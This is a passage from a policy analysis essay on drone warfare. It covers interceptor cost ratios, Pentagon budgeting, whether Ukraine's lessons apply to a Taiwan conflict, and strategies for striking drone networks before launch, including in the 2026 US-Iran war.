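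But the calculation covers only one drone on one day. The ship's value justifies each shot without making the whole campaign affordable. If the enemy sends 100 drones and the ships use one missile on each, the enemy spends $2 million and the Navy spends $200 million. The Navy may also use up missiles that it needs against more dangerous weapons and cannot quickly replace. In October 2026, Carlton Haelig of CNAS wrote that the war with Iran had taken "a tremendous toll" on the American munitions stockpile, including its high-end interceptors.

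Cheaper interceptors would help more. The table compares the price of the 2024 naval missile with prices given in 2026, assuming every shot hits. *Cheap Missiles, Not Drones, Will Win the Next Air War* (Goncharuk, 2026) provides the two middle rows and the $20,000 to $50,000 range for a jet-powered attack drone. The last row uses the Vandenberg Coalition's price for Ukrainian interceptor drones.

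| Defender's weapon | Price | Cost against a $20,000 drone | Cost against a $50,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Missile 2 (2024) | $2 million | 100 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| Western missile, low end | $500,000 | 25 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Iranian 358 missile | $90,000 | 4.5 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000 to $5,000 | 0.15–0.25 to 1 | 0.06–0.1 to 1 |

Only the interceptor drone costs less than its target, and it is also the weapon that Russia is working hardest to defeat. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who chaired Ukraine's AI Committee until 2023, reports that Russia is fitting Shaheds with jet engines. These Shaheds can reach about 460 miles per hour, up from 90, while the interceptors reach 280 at most. An interceptor can't catch a jet-powered Shahed from behind, so it has to meet it head-on, which lowers the interceptor's hit rate.

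The defender can afford many misses. A $5,000 interceptor that hits one time in ten costs $50,000 per kill, as much as the most expensive drone in the price range Goncharuk gives. Time is a tighter limit than money. A Shahed flying at 90 miles per hour takes almost seven minutes to cover ten miles, which is enough for a second or third attempt, but at 460 miles per hour it takes less than 80 seconds. The new Shaheds do not always fly that fast, and Goncharuk concedes that interceptor drones have had some success against them when they cruise at 186 miles per hour.

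Lasers might eventually cost about a dollar a shot, but Kurilla, who had three experimental ones in Iraq, warned that the systems themselves were expensive and "not the panacea". Lee, in comments to Air & Space Forces Magazine, proposed dealing with the cost problem by targeting the networks that supply and train drone operators.

### Adapting faster than the budget allows

A cheap interceptor that works this year may fail next year, so a military must also be able to change what it buys. In her testimony, Lee called the Pentagon's planning and budgeting system "too linear and inflexible" for a war in which each side keeps countering the other's latest move. She thought two years of fighting in Ukraine had made this obvious.

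Congress is part of the problem. When it fails to pass a budget on time, it usually keeps the government running with a continuing resolution, which holds spending at the previous year's level. The Pentagon then often cannot start a new program or increase production until the full budget passes. A delay of several months matters little to a submarine program, but a drone design can become obsolete in that time. Lee backed a proposal from a commission on defense budgeting to allow new programs and higher production under a continuing resolution if certain conditions are met.

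She also wanted multiyear contracts, because manufacturers will not build large factories without predictable orders. This conflicts with her call for agility, since a five-year order for one design could leave the military buying obsolete drones. The Pentagon could reduce the conflict by paying for a factory's capacity and letting the design change.

In a journal article drawn from her doctoral dissertation, Lee concludes that competing cultural norms explain the Air Force's "uneven and halting" adoption of the Predator drone. Fighter pilots had come to dominate the service's leadership, and a drone flown from the ground did not fit easily into their idea of an air force. She writes in her notes that Congress routinely provided extra money for more Predators, and that until 2016 drone pilots had only one base where they could hope to command a wing, an important step toward becoming a general.

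Other scholars give culture less weight. *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (2020), a Naval Postgraduate School dissertation on ten Air Force and Navy drone programs, found that neither culture, nor institutions, nor rational calculation alone could explain which drones the services adopted. Lee's testimony is compatible with this, since she blames the budget process and the lack of an agreed plan as well as service culture.

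Lee wanted the services to lead, but her own history of the Predator suggests that they will need outside pressure from the start. She cited the way the Army and Air Force developed AirLand Battle, the 1980s doctrine for fighting the Soviet Union, when their leaders agreed on 31 initiatives and carried them out. At the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing, Commissioner Randall Schriver objected that the services were not embracing the uncrewed systems she recommended and might even feel threatened by them. Lee conceded that they were falling short and that "some external pressure is required", from the Pentagon's civilian leaders and perhaps from Congress. Replicator was an example of such pressure, since it came from the deputy secretary and not from a service.

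The problem remained two years later. Osburg and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that large numbers of cheap, adaptable drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with bigger forces. They argued that this would require the Pentagon to change its doctrine, training, organization and personnel policies together, and to make its culture more agile.

### Whether the lessons apply to a war over Taiwan

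All of this depends on Ukraine's experience being relevant to the Pacific. There are serious reasons to doubt that it is, most obviously the distances involved. An FPV drone with a 12-mile range is no use to an American unit hundreds of miles from the Taiwan Strait. CNAS (2024) found that geography puts the United States at a significant disadvantage because it needs drones with long range and endurance, which will inevitably cost more than those used in Ukraine.

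Quadcopters lack the range for the Pacific, but some other cheap drones can fly far enough. The Shahed-136, which costs $30,000 to $50,000, has a reported range slightly greater than the 1,000 nautical miles in Lee's article. But it flies slowly to a fixed target, which is its main weakness in the Pacific. At 90 miles per hour, it would need almost 13 hours to fly 1,000 nautical miles, while a transport ship moving at 15 knots could cross the strait in about six. The drone would have to take off before the fleet sailed or start from much closer, and it would still have to find a moving ship. Adding the necessary speed, sensors and guidance would raise its price.

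Taiwan is in a much better position because an invasion fleet would have to come to it. An article published by CIMSEC, a forum on naval affairs, urges Taiwan to use lessons from Ukraine to build a drone industry around its own defensive needs. This fits Lee's distinction between the two countries. The Institute for the Study of War's *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics* says that some lessons apply directly, since a successful amphibious invasion ends in ground combat, but others need major adaptation.

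A second doubt is that Ukraine uses so many drones partly as a substitute for firepower that the United States already has. Ukraine was short of artillery shells and could not control the air. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, is among those who warn against copying Ukraine, including in Foreign Affairs in December 2025. Layton Mandle (2026), writing for the Army War College, likewise argues that drones have brought tactical advances without making conventional forces obsolete, and wants the Pentagon to balance spending on new technology against readiness for conventional war.

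Shortage explains why Ukraine turned to drones so early, but it cannot fully explain their use in the war. Russia had far more shells but still went on to build FPV drones in similar numbers. Skeptics would have to show that an army with plenty of artillery and aircraft gains little from adding drones, and Russia's behavior is evidence against that.

Control of the air is the stronger part of their case. In *Dispersed, Disguised, and Degradable*, a RAND study, Hvizda, Frederick and colleagues trace many of the difficulties seen in Ukraine to the failure of either side to win air superiority. They expect Western air forces to control the skies in a war between NATO and Russia, but think a struggle like Ukraine's could arise in the Pacific. The Pacific may therefore be the theater where the contest in the air is most like Ukraine's, even though its distances are the least similar.

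Goncharuk proposes cheap missiles instead. He thinks propeller drones have reached physical limits of speed and altitude, and he would use them mainly to carry two to ten small missiles each. He wants an autonomous interceptor that costs from a few thousand dollars to the low tens of thousands. By his own account, no such missile exists, because nobody has built one on the necessary scale. Missiles also need specialized engineers, tightly regulated components and sensors that can withstand much greater stress. Goncharuk runs a company that develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, so he has a commercial interest in some of what he recommends. His evidence that faster drones are harder to intercept is persuasive, but his price is unproven until a manufacturer delivers thousands of missiles at that price.

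The choice between drones and missiles may also matter less than he suggests. Hvizda and colleagues expect commanders to treat cruise missiles and one-way attack drones as part of the same spectrum of weapons and choose between them based on the mission. They recommend that the Pentagon buy affordable long-range munitions and speed up large investments in one-way attack drones. Connor Keating's *Mass Drones to Save Missiles* similarly proposes using large numbers of long-range drones alongside a limited stock of precision missiles. If cheap drones can hit the easier targets or exhaust the defenses, the supply of expensive missiles will last longer.

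China is also studying the war in Ukraine. Maryanne Kivlehan-Wise, who testified alongside Lee, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China already saw uncrewed systems as key to future warfare before Russia invaded, and that the war had strengthened that view. Chinese writers had also begun to take more seriously the possibility of a long war over Taiwan. Goncharuk points to Chinese work on cheap defenses, including the FK-3000, a vehicle that carries 96 missiles to counter drone swarms. American planners cannot assume that drones that work against Russian defenses in 2026 will get through Chinese ones.

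Lee's position is therefore plausible but unproven. To prove it, the Pentagon would have to demonstrate a drone that can fly about 1,000 nautical miles, find a moving warship under heavy jamming and still be cheap enough to lose by the hundred. Supporters of air denial would have to show that a large defensive drone force, in place before a war, deters an attacker from invading. Current American orders won't settle either question, since a $7,500 drone is unlikely to have the range Lee's plan requires.

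## The case for stopping drones before they are launched

In their January 2024 article, Lushenko and Lee make the full case for stopping drones before takeoff. Lee sees this as an answer to the high cost of shooting them down. The military calls jamming or shooting down a drone after takeoff action "right of launch". Action "left of launch" comes earlier and targets the supplies, factories, trainers and operators that drones depend on.

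### The argument and its premises

Lushenko and Lee write that the US government has concentrated on right-of-launch tools, such as nets, lasers and jammers, which are used against drones already launched. This lets the enemy choose the time and place of each attack. Defenders also use up costly munitions designed for other targets. Lushenko and Lee expect AI to make defense even harder by enabling swarms large enough to overwhelm a base or a ship.

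Those premises would justify better defenses as much as an offensive strategy. The case for offense depends more on the next premise, that anyone who wants to operate "armed, automated, and networked drones at scale" still needs supply lines, factories and training. Cheap drones may be everywhere, but few organizations can use advanced ones in large numbers. Lushenko and Lee think the United States can find and disrupt those organizations because its special operations forces have long experience against terrorist networks.

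Such networks are difficult to trace because states and armed groups borrow technology, operating methods and manufacturing from each other. The Houthis, for example, reportedly learned to copy the bodies of Iranian drones, and could keep making them after peace talks and an embargo cut off deliveries in 2021. Civilian and military technology also now mix in the same aircraft.

Operating methods spread through training. Fighters from Russia's Wagner Group reportedly taught Hamas to drop bombs from small drones before the attack on Israel of October 7, 2023. This is cited as evidence that operators need training, although the war in Ukraine has made the opposite view popular. States also learn from armed groups. The Islamic State's drone campaign of 2017, and later the fighting in Ukraine, led some Americans to rethink what forces the Air Force needs.

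The Islamic State set up a state-like bureaucracy to manufacture drones and acquired drone technology from 16 companies in seven countries. Rebels in Myanmar already 3D-print drones, and the United States and Britain have been exploring the method.

The Houthi example complicates Lushenko and Lee's argument. The Houthis already knew how to make a drone's body by the time the embargo took effect, so the embargo could deny them only the parts they could not copy. Disrupting a network works best before the knowledge has spread, but the network is also hardest to notice at that stage.

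### What they propose and what they concede

Lushenko and Lee model their approach on US Northern Command's plan for destroying missiles before launch, which relies on detecting the threat early. Small drones are harder to detect than missiles, so they put more weight on intelligence about the movement of supplies and trainers. They want governments and companies to agree on trade rules under which sellers would report suspicious purchases, such as bulk orders of thermal cameras for delivery near a war zone. They also propose diplomatic pressure, tracking parts through the supply chain, cyber operations and, in some cases, strikes on drone makers.

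Lushenko and Lee acknowledge that the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries to restrict sales of missiles and large drones, is weak. France and Britain belong to it but sold Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates missiles that came close to its limits, and China never joined. Controlling AI software might require stopping people from writing code, which they reject as dystopian. They also acknowledge that striking factories requires political will. They would therefore concentrate on the few actors with the ability and the desire to threaten American interests, mainly middle powers and extremist groups in the Middle East and Africa.

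They also see a role for layered defenses, which use several kinds of weapon to cover different ranges. They draw their warning from Iraq, where Iranian-made roadside bombs killed at least 196 American soldiers between 2005 and 2011 while the military struggled to adapt its vehicles.

### The comparison with roadside bombs

Two months after the article appeared, Lee put the idea more simply to Air & Space Forces Magazine. "We got really good at hunting down IED networks," she said. "Well, drones are flying IEDs." IEDs, or improvised explosive devices, are homemade bombs like those insurgents buried beside roads in Iraq and Afghanistan. She called left-of-launch action "a broader complementary approach" alongside defending individual sites, which is more modest than the article's language about snuffing out drones at their source.

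In *Ghosts of the Road* (War on the Rocks, 2025), US Navy officers Andrew Tenbusch and Trevor Phillips-Levine reject the model. They argue that the United States lost its war against roadside bombs. It spent billions attacking the bombers' networks, defeating the devices and training its troops, but the attacks persisted. Insurgents changed their methods almost overnight, while American countermeasures took months to buy and deliver.

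Lee could be right that the military got good at hunting the networks even if, as her critics say, this did not win the campaign. Whether raids reduce the threat depends on how quickly the enemy can replace what it loses. If insurgents replace a bomb maker within weeks, a unit can raid successfully every night and still face as many bombs the next month.

Tenbusch and Phillips-Levine think drone networks can replace their losses even faster. Roadside bombs took skill to make, but many drones are simple to assemble from parts sold worldwide, about 90 percent of which come from China's supply chain. The pilot is therefore the most important person, but new pilots can train quickly on simulators, and autonomy will make their skill matter less. Tenbusch and Phillips-Levine would therefore focus on training troops and defeating drones in flight.

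This objection is strong for quadcopters and FPV drones but weaker for the Shahed, which is much larger and comes from factories that satellites can see. It also understates the importance of pilots, who are probably hard to replace, since both armies in Ukraine make the other's drone crews a priority target. Ukraine once attacked 46 Russian drone operating sites along a single stretch of front.

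The Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria more closely resembled the enemy Lushenko and Lee had in mind. Later in January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan, and the United States retaliated with airstrikes. According to FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025), the strikes reduced the militias' launches for a time, but the militias resumed launching drones after Israel attacked Iranian-linked targets. The base's radar had detected the drone, but the soldiers on duty missed it because a friendly drone was returning. Better training might have given the other soldiers there time to take cover, which supports Tenbusch and Phillips-Levine's argument.

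### Russia and China

Stopping drones before launch is harder when the effort starts late, as Russia's Shahed production shows. Iran helped Russia build a Shahed factory, and in March 2024 General Kurilla told Congress that Russia was launching more than 100 a week from its own production. Christina Harward's estimate for June 2025 works out to more than 600 a week. Interrupting the transfer of Iranian designs and trainers in 2022 might have delayed Russian production, but by 2024 Russia no longer needed them.

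Ukraine has since attacked the factories. CSIS recommended such strikes in May 2025, along with cutting off Chinese electronics. Russia has responded by expanding and protecting its main Shahed plant, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, a region east of Moscow. Zoria (2026), in *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles*, describes new construction there in September. The same month, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* put the area of the plant's underground workshops at about 42,000 square meters, roughly six soccer fields. Kliszcz (2026), in *Russia beefs up defenses around key drone production site after Ukrainian strikes*, reported that Russia had also strengthened the site's air defenses by October.

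*Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that a planned carbon fiber plant could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise Shahed-type output 78 percent by 2029. If both numbers describe the same increase, Russia already makes about 36,000 Shahed-type drones a year, or 3,000 a month. Ukraine's strikes have forced Russia to spend money on concrete and air defense and may have slowed the growth in production, but they have not stopped it.

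Ukraine also lacked some of the weapons it needed. In the fall of 2025, Washington turned down Ukraine's request for Tomahawk cruise missiles to use against targets including Russia's drone factories. A few months later, the United States was bombing the same kind of factory in Iran, as Euromaidan Press' *US is hitting Iran's drone factories* (2026) points out. Lushenko and Lee had made political will a condition, and Washington had it for striking Iran but not for helping Ukraine strike Russia.

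Losing Starlink may have hurt Russia's drones more in 2026 than any other measure, including strikes. Russian forces lost access after Ukraine negotiated with SpaceX to cut them off. This is close to the cooperation with companies that Lushenko and Lee proposed. It worked because a single American company controlled something Russia could not easily replace, which is rarely the case for drone parts.

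China is the hardest case because the trade measures depend on suppliers cooperating, or on governments being able to force them to, and China is the main supplier. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a study which found that China had ordered a million one-way attack drones for delivery by 2026, and which warned that the United States could lose a war over Taiwan without large stocks of better counter-drone weapons. Bombing factories on the Chinese mainland would greatly widen any war, and Lushenko and Lee do not propose it. Their approach could disrupt China's exports to armed groups and perhaps, in wartime, its launch sites, but American forces would still have to stop most of the drones after launch.

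### The 2026 war with Iran

The fullest test so far began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, aimed in part to destroy Iran's drones and the factories that made them. Iran was the kind of middle power Lushenko and Lee had written about, and the two air forces soon had broad freedom to operate over its territory.

Iran and its allied militias launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones before the ceasefire of April 7, according to Farzin Nadimi in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)*. Defenders shot down about 90 percent. The rest did serious damage because many valuable targets lie close to Iran. A strike on a command center at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait killed six American soldiers on March 1. On March 27, a combined missile and drone attack on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia destroyed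 an E-3, one of the Air Force's few radar command aircraft, and injured more than ten service members.

Iran fired 85 to 90 percent of its drones in the first two or three weeks, or roughly 180 to 280 a day. By early April it was firing 20 to 50 a day. The best argument for both striking drones before launch and intercepting them afterward is that the two effects multiply. If an enemy launches 200 drones a day and the defenders stop 90 percent, 20 get through. If strikes cut the launches to 20, only two get through, and the defenders need a tenth as many interceptors.

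It is less clear how much of the reduction the strikes caused. In *Between Attrition and Adaptation*, Can Kasapoğlu warns that a launch rate does not measure what an enemy has left, since Iran may have been saving or moving its drones. Iran and its militias reportedly carried out about 137 drone strikes on the last day of the fighting, so they had been holding some drones back.

The American estimates of the damage also measure different things. The table lists the estimates that Kasapoğlu and Nadimi report, along with one from CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution*.

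| Date of estimate | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth day of the war | Drone launches | Down 83 percent |
| End of March | Drone launches | Down more than 90 percent |
| End of March | Production sites and machinery | About two-thirds damaged or destroyed |
| End of March | Stockpiles, launch equipment and crews | About half damaged or destroyed |
| Around the end of March | Overall drone capability | About one-third confirmed destroyed |
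| After the ceasefire | Arsenal and industry together | Up to 85 percent damaged or destroyed |
| By June | Drone arsenal | 40 percent remaining |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting damaged sites together with destroyed ones, and some from the final week of heavy strikes. The launchers were especially hard to eliminate. Deccan Herald's *In Iran war, cheap drones remain wild card* notes that a Shahed fits under a tarp in the bed of a large pickup, and US Central Command said that Iran was launching from crowded parts of cities.

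Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was wrong, or at least not right for long, when he said in early April that Iran could no longer build drones or missiles. Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, counts strikes on more than 20 sites in the drone industry and judges the damage severe, but he thinks Iran can still assemble hundreds or even thousands of new weapons from parts it finished before the war. Western officials went further in an October 10 Bloomberg report, which Ben Ari (2026) summarized in *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*. They said Iran had preserved its production facilities and could replenish its stocks. The White House rejected the report.

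Lamson is more persuasive on the condition of the factories because he bases his assessment on individual sites, while the officials were anonymous. But Iran can still threaten American bases for now by assembling drones from old parts. In the longer term, the threat depends on whether Iran can buy new parts when the old ones run out. In Part 2 of *Iran's Drone Strategy*, Nadimi estimated that Iran could again sustain mass attacks within six to twelve months if nobody disrupted its suppliers. He recommends sanctions, customs intelligence and pressure on Chinese intermediaries, much the same measures Lushenko and Lee proposed in 2024.

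These measures have a discouraging history. Croucher (2026), in *How Iran can still build missiles*, traces American action against Iran's missile suppliers back two decades. In one case, prosecutors unsealed charges in 2023 over a network's attempts to buy a high-speed camera between 2005 and 2009. The supply lines still appear to be open. Drone parts are even easier to find, and Iran Watch, in *The Private Companies Propelling Iran's Drone Industry*, doubts that export controls can do much about technology available almost everywhere. Kasapoğlu gives one reason for hope. Although China supplies more than 60 percent of the electronics in Iran's Shaheds, many components come from American, European and Japanese companies, whose governments can at least require them to watch their distributors.

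### How the argument has developed

Lushenko has since given more attention to defense. He is now chief strategist of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which the Pentagon created in August 2025 to coordinate its work against drones. In May 2026, he and Amoroso argued in *How to Protect the United States Against Drones* that buying more equipment would not be enough to protect American territory. They want federal agencies, the military and local police to share data and agree on who may act. They would give the most important sites the best defenses and have others rely on measures such as hardening and concealment. They compare drones to cars, which governments made safer with rules and barriers without trying to secure every road.

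The change partly reflects the subject, because an agency protecting a stadium in Ohio cannot bomb a workshop, and the drone overhead may belong to a hobbyist. Lushenko and Amoroso still want forces abroad to hunt drones and the systems that control them, and they write that the best defense is often "a good offense". Lee did not contribute to the article, so it isn't evidence that her view has changed.

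*Defeating the Drones* (2026), by the retired Air Force brigadier general Houston Cantwell, is closer to the 2024 argument. He wrote it for the Mitchell Institute, where Lee used to work. Cantwell calls the defense of individual bases "necessary but insufficient" and wants to attack factories, supply chains, storage sites and operators as well. He cites as precedent the Allied bombing of German aircraft factories and ball-bearing plants in World War II. He also wants the Air Force to take over the main responsibility for defending its bases against small drones from the Army, a change that would bring the Air Force money and people.

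Cantwell relies too much on a claim by General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the United States had destroyed Iran's ability to rebuild its weapons industry "for years to come". Caine said that strikes had hit every factory that produced Shaheds, but a factory can keep working after it is hit, and the evidence from October makes "years" look doubtful for drones. Cantwell himself reports that Iran could still carry out 60 to 90 drone attacks a day six weeks into the war.

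He is also writing about a war that has already started, so commanders can bomb a factory without deciding whether to start a war. Lushenko and Lee wanted to act earlier. That may mean seizing a shipment bound for a militia, but attacking a state's factories can start a war. Iran launched its thousands of drones only after the United States and Israel attacked.
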